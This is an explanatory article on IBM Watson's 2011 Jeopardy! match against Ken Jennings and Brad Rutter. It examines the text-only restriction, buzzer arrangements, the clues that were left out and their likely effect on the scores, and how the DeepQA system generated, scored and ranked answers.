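# IBM Watson on Jeopardy!: the text-only restriction and how to judge the comparison with human players

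## The quiz show, the machine and the 2011 match

Watson is a computer system that IBM built to answer questions in ordinary English. In February 2011 it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* on American television against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's two most successful contestants at the time, and finished with more than three times the score of either. The score alone does not show how Watson compares with people, because it combines knowledge with buzzer speed, judgment about when not to answer, and betting skill, so judging the result starts with the rules of the game.

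### How *Jeopardy!* works

The present version of the show has run since 1984. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), IBM's technical account of the project, describes the rules in detail. Three contestants play three rounds. The first two rounds use a board of thirty squares, each hiding a clue, arranged in six columns by category and five rows by dollar value. Some category titles are plain ("history") and others are puns ("tutu much", for clues about ballet). Dollar values double in the second round, called Double Jeopardy.

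A clue is a statement, and the contestant must name the thing it describes, in the form of a question. In a chess category, a clue about a manoeuvre from the 1500s that involves two pieces of the same colour calls for "What is castling?" Many clues are less direct. *What Is I.B.M.'s Watson?* (Thompson, 2010), a magazine report from IBM's laboratory, gives one from a practice game: "Classic candy bar that's a female Supreme Court justice". Watson correctly responded, "What is Baby Ruth Ginsburg?"

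The player in control of the board picks a square. The clue appears to everyone and the host reads it aloud. Nobody may respond until the host finishes, when a light comes on around the board and the players' hand-held buttons start to work. Whoever presses first ("buzzes in") wins the right to respond and has five seconds to speak. A player who presses before the light comes on cannot press again for a moment, which is long enough to lose the clue to a rival. Ferrucci and colleagues put this lockout at half a second, while Jennings, on his website, puts it at about a fifth of a second.

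A correct response adds the clue's value to the player's score and gives that player the next choice of square. A wrong one subtracts the same amount and reopens the clue to the others. A player who is right with probability *p* therefore gains on average (2*p* − 1) times the clue's value by responding, so a guess raises the expected score only when *p* is above one half. Good contestants need to judge how sure they are as well as know the answers. This simple calculation ignores what rivals might do with the clue, and the true threshold shifts with the state of the game. In *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, a study by members of the IBM team, Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2013) derive a threshold of exactly one half, under some simplifying assumptions, for the last player left after both opponents have answered wrongly.

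Three squares, one in the first round and two in the second, hide a Daily Double. Only the player who uncovers it may respond, and that player must bet and then respond, even if unsure. The bet can be anything from $5 up to the player's whole score or the highest clue value in the round, whichever is larger. A correct response earns the next pick, so a player who is doing well has more chances to find these squares.

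The last round, Final Jeopardy, has one clue and no buzzer. The players see the category, privately bet anything up to their full score, and have thirty seconds to write a response. The player with the highest total wins. In an ordinary episode, the winner keeps the money and returns for the next game. In some special contests, including the 2011 match, the show adds up the scores of two games.

### Why IBM took up the game

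IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and brought the company enormous publicity. But playing chess very well solved no customer's problem, as Thompson recounts, and IBM made little profit from it. IBM's executives wanted another contest on that scale, this time one that would lead to a product. A slide in Ferrucci (2010), a presentation titled *Building Watson* like the technical article, lists the requirements under the motto "The Next Deep Blue": scientific advance, relevance to IBM's customers, and a hold on the public imagination.

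Time's *10 Questions for IBM's Watson* traces the choice of *Jeopardy!* to a dinner in 2004. Charles Lickel, a research manager at IBM, was out with colleagues when nearly all the other customers crowded round the televisions to watch Jennings during his winning run. Lickel took the idea back to the company. The idea suited IBM's business because question answering, the branch of computing that tries to return an answer instead of a list of documents, had obvious buyers. Law firms search case law for precedents, and help-desk staff search product databases with a customer on the line.

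Most of IBM's researchers thought the project hopeless. Quiz clues, unlike chess, don't follow strict rules that translate easily into calculation. One of Thompson's examples is "The name of this hat is elementary, my dear contestant". A person recognizes the reference to Sherlock Holmes and thinks of a deerstalker, but a program that matches keywords has almost nothing to go on. In government-run competitions, the best question-answering systems of the time got about 70 percent of much simpler questions right, and could take minutes over each. Ferrucci and colleagues report that IBM's existing system got only 13 percent right when tested on 500 old *Jeopardy!* clues. Even on the 5 percent of clues where it was most confident, it was wrong more than half the time.

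David Ferrucci, a computer scientist who ran an IBM department working on language analysis, took on the project. By his account, senior executives had spent several years looking for someone in the company to lead it, and he was the only one willing. He was ambitious, and he told Thompson that if he did not try, somebody else might, and "then bang, you are irrelevant". In a feasibility study at the end of 2006, his group estimated that the project would take three to five years. In 2007 his superiors gave him that much time and a team of 15, which later grew to about 25.

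It took almost four years from there, or five according to IBM's company history page *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*. After more than two years, the software could work out reasonable responses but needed about two hours for each. The team cut that to a few seconds on DeepQA, the question-answering architecture it had designed for the purpose. According to Thompson, the machine's answers were good enough by 2008 to beat some of the weaker *Jeopardy!* champions on paper, and IBM telephoned the show's executive producer, Harry Friedman, who said, "Because it's I.B.M., we took it seriously." Watson then played more than 100 sparring games against former contestants on a replica set. It also passed the show's test for would-be contestants, according to the announcement reprinted in ABC7 Chicago's *IBM's 'Watson' computer competes on 'Jeopardy!'* (2011).

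### The two champions

Ken Jennings won 74 games in a row in 2004, more than anyone before him, and took home $2,522,700. Brad Rutter had won $3,255,102, the most of any player on the show, according to Paramount Press Express' *Jeopardy! and IBM Announce Charities to Benefit From Watson Competition* (2011). Rutter's original run in 2000 was short only because the rules then retired a champion after five wins. He came back to win three tournaments, in 2001, 2002 and 2005. Adam Nedeff, a researcher for the National Archives of Game Show History, writes that Rutter beat Jennings in three consecutive games in the 2005 tournament.

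IBM chose strong opponents in Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Tesauro and colleagues call them arguably the two best human players ever, and no other pair had comparable records. Those records were at least five years old by the time of the match, though, and IBM had made good use of the time since. One of its engineers told Jennings after the match that the team had gone over his old games again and again.

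### The match, game by game

The producers and IBM recorded the match on 14 January 2011 at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York. A monitor with a glowing blue globe stood at the middle lectern, between the two men, while the computer filled a room elsewhere. Under the agreed text-only restriction, Watson received each clue as electronic text, and the match left out clues that depended on pictures, sound or spoken instructions. IBM's programmers, executives and clients sat in the audience. In Slate, Jennings called the match "an away game for humanity".

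The two games then aired over three evenings, on 14, 15 and 16 February, which is why some reports mention two matches and others three. The prizes were $1,000,000 for first place, $300,000 for second and $200,000 for third. They depended only on finishing order, so the dollars on the scoreboard served as points.

The first evening covered only the opening round of the first game, which ended with Watson and Rutter tied at $5,000 and Jennings at $2,000. IBM's company history mistakenly places this tie at the start of the second game. Jennings said afterwards that he had felt like the underdog and begun too aggressively, losing money on two high-value clues.

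Watson won the game easily on the second evening. The Associated Press (2011) counted only five correct responses from Jennings and Rutter together in the thirty clues of the Double Jeopardy round. The Final Jeopardy category was U.S. Cities, and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named for a battle. Jennings and Rutter both wrote Chicago. Watson's response was "What is Toronto?????", with question marks that signalled very low confidence, as IBM's researchers explained to Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'*. Watson lost only the $947 it had staked and finished the game more than $25,000 ahead of Rutter and more than $30,000 ahead of Jennings.

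The second game was much closer. HPCwire's *Watson Goes Undefeated in Three Night Jeopardy Series* (2011) shows Jennings ahead after the first round, and at one point in Double Jeopardy he led Watson by $15,000 to $6,273. To overcome his deficit in the two-game total, he needed to bet a large sum on a Daily Double and answer correctly. Watson found one in the Nonfiction category, and Jennings became convinced by elimination that the last one was in one of two squares under "Legal E's". He chose the $1,200 clue, which was an ordinary one. Watson won the next pick and found the Daily Double behind the $1,600 clue in the same column. IBM's researchers conceded to Markoff that if Jennings had won a key Daily Double late in the game, the match might have come down to the final clue.

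The table brings together the scores that Markoff and HPCwire reported. Subtraction supplies the two men's totals for the second game.

| Stage | Watson | Jennings | Rutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, after the first round | $5,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Game 1, final | $35,734 | $4,800 | $10,400 |
| Game 2, after the first round | $4,800 | $8,600 | $2,400 |
| Game 2, after Double Jeopardy | $23,440 | $18,200 | $5,600 |
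| Game 2, final | $41,413 | $19,200 | $11,200 |
| Match total | $77,147 | $24,000 | $21,600 |

All three players got the last clue right (it pointed to Bram Stoker, who wrote *Dracula*), so each gained what they had bet. Watson's betting program staked $17,973, the most it could without risking the match, which was decided by the total of both games. Before the clue, Watson had $59,174 over the two games. Jennings had $23,000 and could reach at most $41,200, by staking his whole score for the night and being right. A wrong answer would have left Watson with $41,201, one dollar more than that. HPCwire explained the bet as a defence against Jennings, who could have won the second game by betting high, but the arithmetic fits the two-game total better.

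Jennings's $1,000 bet similarly secured second place, which paid $100,000 more than third. Even a wrong response would have left him with $22,000, and Rutter could reach at most $21,600. Under his response Jennings wrote "I, for one, welcome our new computer overlords", a line adapted from *The Simpsons*.

Almost a quarter of Watson's final $77,147 came from its bet on a single clue that all three contestants answered correctly. Before that clue, Watson led by $59,174 to $23,000 and $16,000. That is still a rout, and perhaps a fairer picture of the play.

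IBM gave its million-dollar prize to two charities, World Vision and World Community Grid, and Jennings and Rutter each gave away half of their prizes. "IBM knocked my socks off with how fast they've caught up," Jennings said in a statement in Paramount Press Express' *Watson Wins 'Jeopardy!' The IBM Challenge* (2011). He and Ferrucci described the victory differently. Ferrucci wrote that a computer had been better than the human experts at answering a broad range of questions in natural language. Jennings, in his essay for Slate, thought that Watson's way of working through a clue sounded much like his own, but that he could not match its timing on the buzzer.

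## Find out what the machine was given and what it was spared

Ferrucci's statement that a computer had outdone human experts on a broad range of questions applies only to the questions in the match. IBM and Jeopardy Productions, the company that makes the show, had agreed to leave out two kinds of clue that ordinary contestants face and to send Watson the rest electronically. The comparison with Jennings and Rutter therefore holds only for the part of the game that remained.

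### The clues that IBM and the show left out

Ferrucci and colleagues define both kinds. A player can answer an audiovisual clue only by watching or listening to something. In their example, from a category called "Picture This", the board shows a B-52 bomber and the clue asks for the "alphanumeric name of the fearsome machine seen here". Those words alone would fit dozens of aircraft and tanks, but anyone who recognizes the plane can answer at once.

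A special-instruction clue belongs to a category that the host must first explain aloud. In "Decode the Postal Codes", the host tells the players that they will get a word made of two postal abbreviations and must name the two states. For the clue "Vain", the answer is Virginia (VA) and Indiana (IN). Without the explanation, a player would have only the category title and the word "Vain" to work from.

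The match kept wordplay and puzzle clues as long as the host did not have to explain them. Regular contestants already know the rules of categories such as "Before and After", where two answers overlap by a word. A clue about the Beatles spending a typical day running from George Romero's zombies calls for "A Hard Day's Night of the Living Dead". They also know that answers in "Rhyme Time" must rhyme, as in "soccer locker" for the place where Pelé stores his ball. The match also kept some rarer categories in which players have to work out what the puzzle is as the clues go by. Ferrucci and colleagues estimate that puzzles make up 2 to 3 percent of all clues, an average of one or two per sixty-clue game. But puzzles usually fill a whole category of five, so a player should meet one such category every three or four games, and the team found that getting all five wrong often means losing the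 game.

Watson had no Internet connection during the game. IBM's reason, as Nosowitz reported in *In Warmup Match, Jeopardy All-Stars Defeated By IBM's Supercomputer Watson*, was that Jennings and Rutter had none either. The game kept its usual Daily Doubles and Final Jeopardy.

### One clue, from the board to the scoreboard

David Gondek, an IBM researcher who worked on Watson's strategy, described the machine's side of the game two months before the broadcast. With his account, we can follow a clue from the first evening that required contestants to name the decade in which the crossword puzzle and the Oreo cookie first appeared.

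When a clue appeared on the board, the show's system sent the same words to Watson as a text message over TCP/IP. According to Gondek (2010), in *How Watson "sees," "hears," and "speaks" to play Jeopardy!*, the text reached Watson's processors just as the image reached its opponents' retinas. An interface program IBM wrote for the match passed data between the show's computers and Watson's components. While the host, Alex Trebek, read the clue aloud, DeepQA processed the text and produced a response with a confidence score.

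When Trebek finished, a show operator switched on the light that tells contestants they may buzz, and Watson received an electronic signal at the same instant. If its confidence was high enough, Watson could then trigger a solenoid, a coil that drives a metal plunger when current passes through it. The plunger pressed the same type of button that the two men were holding. How much the signal helped Watson against human reflexes is a question of buzzer timing, separate from input. Jennings buzzed first on this clue, and the interface program registered that a rival had rung in.

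Jennings answered that it was the 1920s, which was wrong. Watson could not hear him or Trebek's ruling. The interface program inferred what had happened from score changes and the flow of the game, sometimes from conflicting signals. So when Jennings lost $1,000, the program had evidence that his response was wrong, but not of what he had said. The buzzers reopened and Watson rang in. An operator prompted it to speak, timing the prompt so that it would not talk over the host, but had no control over the words. A synthetic voice then gave the 1920s again.

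"No, Ken said that," Trebek replied, according to *IBM computer, Jeopardy! champ tied after first day* (Lefkow, 2011). Rutter then gave the correct answer, the 1910s. The mistake cost Watson $1,000, according to the clue-by-clue scores in *Humans Fight, But Watson's Chips Beat Quiz Champs* (Prickett Morgan, 2011). Prickett Morgan believed this was the only time in the three evenings that Watson repeated another player's wrong answer.

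The money Watson lost by repeating a rival's wrong answer was trivial beside its margin of victory. But the mistake shows that the terms were uneven. A rival's wrong answer is useful because it rules out a candidate, and a person about to say "the 1920s" would have stayed silent or tried the next decade. Watson received the clues as text but not its rivals' wrong responses, though a typist could have sent those the same way.

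### The "leg" ruling

The same round produced a stranger case, in the category "Olympic Oddities". According to The Jeopardy! Fan, a website that follows the show, the clue asked for the "anatomical oddity" of George Eyser, an American who won the parallel bars at the 1904 Olympics. Eyser had lost a leg when a train ran over him, and he competed on a wooden one. Jennings guessed that Eyser had only one hand. Watson then responded "What is a leg?"

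Trebek at first accepted Watson's response. The show's officials then reversed him, and the producers cut the acceptance from the broadcast. The officials reasoned that if Rutter had said "a leg" straight after Jennings said "one hand", everyone would have taken him to be correcting Jennings and understood that the leg was missing. Watson could not have been correcting Jennings, because it never received his response. Taken by itself, Watson's answer named a leg as the oddity without saying that it was missing. MIT Technology Review's *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2* gives the correct response as "missing a leg" and counts Watson's as wrong.

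The ruling is defensible, since it judged the response by what it could have meant coming from Watson. But Watson lost $1,000 for words that would have won a player who could hear $1,000. The reversal therefore cost Watson $2,000, twice what it lost by repeating the 1920s. If Watson had stayed silent on the decade clue and kept its credit for "leg", with everything else unchanged, it would have finished the round at $8,000 instead of tying Rutter at $5,000.

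In this instance, Watson's inability to hear counted against it in the judges' ruling as well as in play, so it is hard to call the text-only restriction purely an advantage for IBM.

### Why Watson could not hear or see

Prickett Morgan, who covers IBM's computers for the trade press, interviewed Ferrucci in April 2009, when the company announced the project. Ferrucci told him that the machine would process natural language as people do. Prickett Morgan thought this included sound and images, and he was a little disappointed to learn that Ferrucci meant the program would accept text and break sentences into their parts.

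The public could have known about the text-only restriction from a press report published at the time of the announcement and quoted on Slashdot. The report described terms that IBM had already negotiated with the producers. Watson would receive its questions as electronic text, while the human contestants would see each clue and also hear the host read it.

IBM's team at first considered giving Watson speech recognition, according to *Nova's documentary on IBM's Jeopardy machine*, an online column in which Stephen Baker answered viewers' questions. Baker, a journalist, had spent a year following the project for his book *Final Jeopardy*. The team dropped the idea because it would have added difficulty to a job that was already frightening research groups away. Vision would have needed a major research effort of its own, and as far as Baker knew, nobody seriously considered it. Gondek gave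 Prickett Morgan a similar reason after the match, saying that parsing the clues, finding responses and devising a strategy for choosing squares and betting were hard enough without also having to recognize the speech of three different people.

Watson received the clues as text, so it would have needed speech recognition only to follow the host's rulings and explanations and what Jennings and Rutter said. That would have been a small benefit for a large amount of engineering. Leaving it out made sense for a project about answering questions, even though it left Watson open to mistakes like repeating Jennings's wrong answer about the 1920s.

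### The bargaining over clues and buttons

Text input was the easy part of the negotiation. Each side worried that the other would make the game unfair, and they kept arguing through 2010.

IBM feared that the show's writers, knowing a machine was playing, would choose material that machines handle badly. In an essay for the Los Angeles Times (2011), Baker pointed out that, unlike chess, whose pieces never change, *Jeopardy!* could hold off machines like Watson in later seasons by favouring clues that suit human minds. According to Baker in InformationWeek's *Can The Jeopardy Challenge Help IBM Compete With Apple And Google*, the company worried that the writers would turn its own match into a Turing test, a trial of whether the machine could pass for a person. A board full of riddles built to expose a computer would have shown little about who was better at *Jeopardy!*.

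The producers replied that the writers had already finished the clues for the whole season. They also set aside thirty sets of clues, and an outside company drew the match clues from these at random. This was a good safeguard because the clues had been written for human contestants and neither side could pick a favourable board.

IBM had done all its testing with Watson ringing in electronically. After the two sides reached an initial agreement in early 2010, the producers asked for a physical finger that would press the buzzer. By Baker's account in InformationWeek, this upset IBM's team, because they were building a brain and the producers now seemed to want a robot with added human limitations. In May the dispute nearly ended plans for the match, but IBM gave way in order to appear fair.

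By January 2011 IBM was presenting the change more cheerfully. *IBM computer taking on 'Jeopardy!' champs for $1M* (Fitzgerald, 2011) quotes the IBM spokeswoman Jennifer McTighe, who said that the show wanted the game to be as fair as possible and that a human contestant has to hit a buzzer physically. "Now Watson has its own real buzzer," she said. Nosowitz, who watched the practice match that week, thought the button pretty much removed the machine's split-second advantage. The later dispute over buzzer timing shows that this was optimistic, but the mechanical press did add a physical step between Watson's decision and the ring.

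Two smaller matters were the strength of Watson's practice opponents and the location of the match. IBM wanted strong opponents for its sparring games, partly so that it would have a record to point to if Watson lost on television. Baker lists this among the points of contention in SmartData Collective's *WSJ questions and comments about Watson*. A former contestant who beat Watson in all three of his practice matches writes in McKinsey's *Changing the game* that the show had decided to stall the machine's development by sending it weaker players at first. The location caused less trouble. The producers had planned to use their own studio until they saw how much hardware Watson needed. Harry Friedman, the show's executive producer, told Broadcasting & Cable in *Resistance Is Futile* that it seemed safer to leave the machine where it was.

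These agreements were reasonable, and the procedure for choosing clue sets was better than it had to be. But they only dealt with bias within the agreed game. Drawing clue sets at random could not restore the kinds of clue that both sides had already excluded.

### What the missing clues were worth

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often audiovisual and special-instruction clues come up in ordinary games. IBM's paper gives a figure for puzzles but not for these. Any estimate of how leaving them out affects a game therefore has to assume how often they appear, though the clue-by-clue scores Prickett Morgan kept make it possible to say what each such clue would have been worth.

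Daily Doubles and Final Jeopardy depend on bets, so it is best to exclude them. That leaves 57 ordinary clues in each game, or 114 in the match. Watson made $53,200 on them after losses for wrong answers, or about $467 a clue. Jennings made $17,000, or about $149 a clue. The 60 squares in a game's two rounds are worth $54,000, an average of $900 each.

Now replace one ordinary clue with a picture clue of average value, on which Watson scores nothing. Watson gives up the $467 that it would otherwise have made on average. If Jennings wins the clue, he gets $900 in place of his usual $149. The gap between them closes by

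467 + (900 − 149) = $1,218.

If Jennings and Rutter share such clues equally, Jennings averages $450 on each and the gap closes by 467 + (450 − 149) = $768. The table applies these two figures to three numbers of excluded clues per game, assumed for illustration, and rounds the results to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Assumed excluded clues per game | Gap closes by, if the two men share them | Gap closes by, if Jennings wins them all |
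|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2,300 | $3,700 |
| 5 (one full category) | $3,800 | $6,100 |
| 10 (two full categories) | $7,700 | $12,200 |

These amounts are modest relative to the match as a whole. Before the last clue, Watson led Jennings by $36,174 over the two games. Erasing that lead would have taken about thirty excluded clues, a quarter of all the squares on the boards, with Jennings winning every one. No ordinary episode has that many. Jennings could not have won the first game under any assumption, since Watson led him by more than $34,000 going into Final Jeopardy.

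Watson led Jennings by only $5,240 going into Final Jeopardy in the second game. A single category of five picture clues would have been enough to put Jennings ahead if he had won them all. If he had shared them with Rutter, Watson would still have led by about $1,400. An ordinary contestant wins or loses on one game, not on a two-game total, so the text-only restriction matters much more for judging how Watson would do as a regular player than the match score suggests.

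These estimates favor the human players because they assume that one of the two men always answers correctly. They may also underrate Watson, because some video clues could be answered without seeing the video. In The Jeopardy! Fan's *Andy's Mailbag (12/31)* (2023), a reader complains that the show no longer puts the words of its video clues on the screen, which made the film composer Hans Zimmer's quick, accented reading of a few clues about movie scores hard to follow. When the words were on the screen, the text feed could have given Watson much of what viewers had. A score of zero on every excluded clue is therefore the worst case for Watson.

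On the other hand, the estimate leaves out control of the board. Watson found five of the six Daily Doubles in the match and gained a net $6,921 from them. Each picture clue a rival answered correctly would have given that rival the next pick, and with it a chance at a Daily Double. A picture clue behind a Daily Double would have been worse still if Watson had found it, because the player who finds a Daily Double must respond.

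### Was it a fair compromise?

The best argument for the restriction is that people read the clues too. Watson received the same words at the same moment as they appeared on the board in front of Jennings and Rutter. The contest then depended on who understood the clue, knew the answer and got to the button first. It was sensible to keep vision from deciding the score, because if IBM had fitted a camera and Watson had failed on the B-52, viewers would have learned about image recognition in 2011 and almost nothing about question answering, the ability IBM had set out to build.

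Gondek says that the show agreed to omit audio and video clues, as it had for contestants with impaired sight or hearing. Superverbose's *What is the future* (2011), a blog post written after the match, makes the same comparison and notes that the change neutralized Watson's most obvious disadvantage, its inability to see or hear.

The precedent supports less than it seems to. The show drops picture clues for a blind contestant because blindness should not keep a knowledgeable person out of a quiz, and nobody afterwards cites the result as evidence about eyesight. But IBM presented the 2011 match as a measure of how far a computer had come against the best human players, so the abilities that the producers set aside are part of what a reader wants to know. The game was fair, but leaving out those abilities made it less informative as a comparison.

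The text feed was also not quite the same as reading. Watson got the whole clue at once in a form that needed no recognition. Nosowitz noted that it did not have to read the question as its opponents did, who had to take in the words by eye or wait for the host. The difference is probably small for fast readers with several seconds to spare, and Watson needed those seconds for its own computing. Some viewers still complained afterwards that the electronic feed gave Watson an unfair advantage.

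A more serious objection is that whether the restriction excluded a subject could depend on how the writers presented it. On the first evening Watson did well with Beatles songs, and Lefkow reports that it identified "Maxwell's Silver Hammer" from a clue that quoted the lyric about the hammer coming down. Matching text in this way suits a machine with a large store of documents. If the writers had played a few bars of the record instead, the clue would have been excluded, although it would have asked for the same title and many people would have found it easier. So a high score in a music category shows that Watson could connect written lyrics with titles, but not whether it could recognize a song in the usual sense.

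The match also excluded special-instruction clues, but Watson's inability to hear doesn't explain why. The host's explanation of "Decode the Postal Codes" is a single sentence, which the show could have sent to Watson as text, as it did the clues. Watson would have lacked the ability to take a rule it had just been given and apply it immediately to a word like "Vain", which human contestants do easily. IBM's programmers could prepare special processing for "Rhyme Time", because the category comes back year after year, but not for a rule that a writer had invented for one episode. The puzzle categories without an explanation, which stayed in, require something similar, since players have to guess the rule from examples. But players can work out those rules gradually and sit out the first clue or two.

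Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledged both exclusions, writing that these clues presented very interesting challenges for AI but were out of scope for the contest. The common shorthand that Watson "could not see or hear" is more misleading, because it doesn't explain the exclusion of "Decode the Postal Codes", which a contestant who could only read could still have played.

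## Find out how the machine reached its answers

Watson received the same words as Jennings and Rutter, so the next step is to find out how it used them. A contestant can answer a clue correctly by reasoning or by noticing that a name and a phrase often appear together. Both methods earn the same score, but the second fails when nobody has written the answer down in similar words.

IBM's DeepQA software generated many possible answers to a clue, collected evidence about the plausible ones, and estimated the probability that the best of them was right. The team settled on this design late in 2007. Before that, it had tried to adapt IBM's older question-answering system and had spent months coding algorithms from the research literature, but had little success with either. The new design combined more than 100 techniques, and Ferrucci and colleagues thought the way they combined these mattered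 far more than any single technique.

### Building the library

Watson played without an Internet connection, so IBM had to load everything Watson might need beforehand. The engineers studied old clues to see which subjects came up, then collected encyclopedias, dictionaries, thesauruses, news articles and literary works. PBS NewsHour, whose science correspondent played against the machine, lists the Bible, Wikipedia, the *World Book Encyclopedia*, a large part of the *New York Times* archive and the Internet Movie Database among the sources. Wikipedia's *Watson (computer)* gives the total as 200 million pages, which took up four terabytes of disk space.

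The collection grew partly by an automatic process. Starting from a seed document, the software retrieved related web pages and cut them into short passages that made sense on their own. It scored each passage by how much it added to the seed document and kept the best. This gave Watson more wordings of the same facts, which helps a system that must match clues to differently worded text.

IBM also loaded databases, such as DBpedia, which holds facts as linked records, and WordNet, which records how English words relate to one another. Watson could look up the answer in these databases for fewer than 2 percent of clues. To use a database, the software has to recognize which relation the clue is about. For example, if a clue asks which states a traveller could be entering by crossing Florida's northern border, the software has to extract the relation "borders Florida on the north". Clues use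 so many different relations that even very good detection of the most frequent ones would have helped with about a quarter of clues at best.

### Working out what the clue asks for

When a clue arrived, DeepQA parsed it into its grammatical parts and looked for the focus, the part of the clue that can be replaced with the answer to make a plain statement. In "When hit by electrons, a phosphor gives off electromagnetic energy in this form", the focus is "this form", and replacing it with "light" gives a true sentence.

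Watson looked in each clue for the word that names the type of answer, which IBM calls the lexical answer type. In a clue about castling, for example, it is "maneuver". IBM's team found 2,500 different type words in a sample of 20,000 clues. The 200 most common covered fewer than half of the clues, so preparing a list of possible answers for each of those types would have left out more than half. About 12 percent of clues had no type word, only a pronoun such as "it" or nothing at all. For those, the software had to infer the type from the context, including the category title.

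Some clues contain a smaller question inside a larger one. In one, the player must name the northernmost of the four countries without diplomatic relations with the United States. DeepQA could first find the four countries, which at the time were Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and then pick the northernmost. Kalyanpur, Patwardhan and colleagues describe this method in *Fact-based question decomposition in DeepQA* and show that it improved Watson's play on Final Jeopardy clues. DeepQA could pursue several readings of a clue and rely on the correct one to collect better evidence, so it did not have to decide in advance whether to split the clue.

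### Finding candidates and dropping most of them

DeepQA next produced several hundred candidate answers. It sent multiple queries to several search engines and to its databases. It took some candidates from the titles of the documents it found and others from names inside passages. For a few types of answer, such as U.S. presidents, it could use a complete list.

Watson's search for candidate answers was meant to miss as few correct ones as possible. After much tuning, the correct answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of clues. Watson could not have answered the other 15 percent correctly, however well it scored the candidates afterwards.

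Analyzing every candidate fully would have taken too long, so DeepQA next filtered them with quick tests, such as how likely a candidate was to be the right type of thing. About 100 candidates passed, and the others went straight to the final ranking without further evidence. For each candidate that passed, DeepQA searched its library again, this time requiring the candidate's name to appear alongside the clue's words, and used the passages it found as evidence for or against that candidate.

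### Weighing the evidence

More than 50 programs then scored the evidence, each by different criteria. Ferrucci and colleagues work through several clues that show how differently these programs behave.

The answer to the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" is Richard Nixon. One passage in Watson's library read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". A simple scorer counts the words that the clue and the passage share, giving more weight to rare words. Another looks for the longest similar stretch of text, which here is the date. Both rate Ford and Nixon almost equally, since the same sentence contains both names. A third scorer compares logical forms, which are diagrams of how the terms in a sentence relate to each other. The clue describes the person who received the pardon, and in the passage that is Nixon, the object of the verb, so of the three scorers only this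 one rates Nixon higher than Ford.

For the clue "In 1594 he took a job as a tax collector in ...", Watson's two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau. Thoreau was probably a candidate because he famously went to jail over an unpaid tax, so his name appears in text about tax collectors. Watson could choose between the two by date, without a document that ruled out Thoreau, because Cervantes lived from 1547 to 1616 and Thoreau was not born until 1817.

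The clue "Chile shares its longest land border with this country" shows how frequent mentions can favour a wrong answer. The news often covered a border dispute between Chile and Bolivia, so simple search scores favoured Bolivia. IBM's developers could inspect such a choice through an evidence profile, a chart that groups the scores by kind. Bolivia was ahead on popularity, but Argentina had much stronger support from geography, the wording of passages and the reliability of their sources. Watson correctly ranked Argentina first.

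A clue in slides by IBM (2011) required several of these methods at once. In May 1898, Portugal commemorated the 400th anniversary of an explorer's arrival in India, and the software had to name the explorer. Matching keywords led to "Gary", from a passage that shared many words with the clue but not its meaning. A better passage described Vasco da Gama landing at Kappad Beach on 27 May 1498, but it shares almost nothing with the clue except the month. To use it, the software had to subtract 400 from 1898, place Kappad Beach in India, and treat "landed in" as a paraphrase of "arrival in". Even then, according to the slides, the evidence is not certain.

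Checking whether a candidate is the right type is also harder than it sounds. Ferrucci's 2010 slides use a clue about cell division that asks for the "liquid" cushioning the nucleus, which is cytoplasm. Cytoplasm initially scored only 0.2 as a liquid, while plasma scored 0.7. The library described cytoplasm as a fluid, so the software also had to use the fact that a fluid can be a liquid, which it had learned from large amounts of text. Rejecting every candidate that failed a strict type test could have eliminated the right answer.

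### From hundreds of scores to one confidence

The same answer can appear under several names. A database may list "John Fitzgerald Kennedy" while newspapers write "JFK", and each form then gets only part of the evidence. Gondek, Lally and colleagues explain in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA* how Watson combined such forms before ranking them. Watson used rules for names and places, as well as tables of aliases built from sources such as Wikipedia's redirect pages.

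Merging different forms of a name could go wrong if, for example, the software took "J.F.K." to mean the airport and then gave the airport as its response. To reduce that risk, it ranked the separate forms before merging them and usually kept the one that had ranked higher. Watson could also merge a general answer with a more specific one. In a sparring game, it answered "sword" to a clue about what the Lady of the Lake gave King Arthur. When the host asked it to be more specific, it replied "Excalibur", which it had stored with the first answer.

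The software also had to combine scores from different passages about the same candidate answer. For many scorers it used a decaying sum, which IBM found worked better than the alternatives. The best passage counts in full, the next best counts half, the one after that a quarter, and so on. If one candidate has two passages scoring 0.9 and 0.8, and another has five scoring 0.4 each, simple addition puts the second ahead by 2.0 to 1.7, but the decaying sum puts the first ahead by 1.3 to about 0.8.

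Finally, a trained model turned each candidate's scores into a confidence. It used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ))

Here each x is a score, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. If the terms in the inner brackets add up to 0, the confidence is 50 percent. A total of 2 gives about 88 percent, and −2 gives about 12 percent. The model learned the weights from about 25,000 old clues with known answers. These supplied 5.7 million pairs of a clue and a candidate answer, each described by 550 numbers. The team also tried neural networks, decision trees and other methods, but logistic regression consistently did better.

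Some of those 550 numbers compare a candidate with the other candidates for the same clue. Being a city is strong evidence for a candidate if it is the only city among them, but means little if nearly all of them are cities. The model's input also showed when a scorer had nothing to measure, as when a clue contains no date, because a missing score means something different from a score of zero.

The model ran in stages. One stage kept the best 100 candidates, and a later one reconsidered only the best five, using weights suited to close decisions. Clues about dates, numbers or puzzles had their own weights, as did clues with no word naming the type of answer. Another stage could pass evidence between related candidates. For example, one clue asks for a country, joking that you can visit it by flying into Sunan International Airport, or not visit it at all. Most documents place the airport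 in Pyongyang, so that name gathered the most textual support. The software could credit some of this evidence to North Korea because it recognized that Pyongyang is in North Korea.

Watson finished with a ranked list of answers and a confidence for each. On an ordinary clue, it tried to buzz only if its top confidence passed a threshold. Nedeff describes this threshold as depending on the scores and the clues still on the board.

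### Two hours on one processor

An early version of Watson ran on a single processor and needed two hours for each response. IBM then spread the work over 2,500 processor cores, which cut the time to between three and five seconds. The version that Ferrucci showed PBS NewsHour had 2,880 cores in 90 servers and about 15 terabytes of memory.

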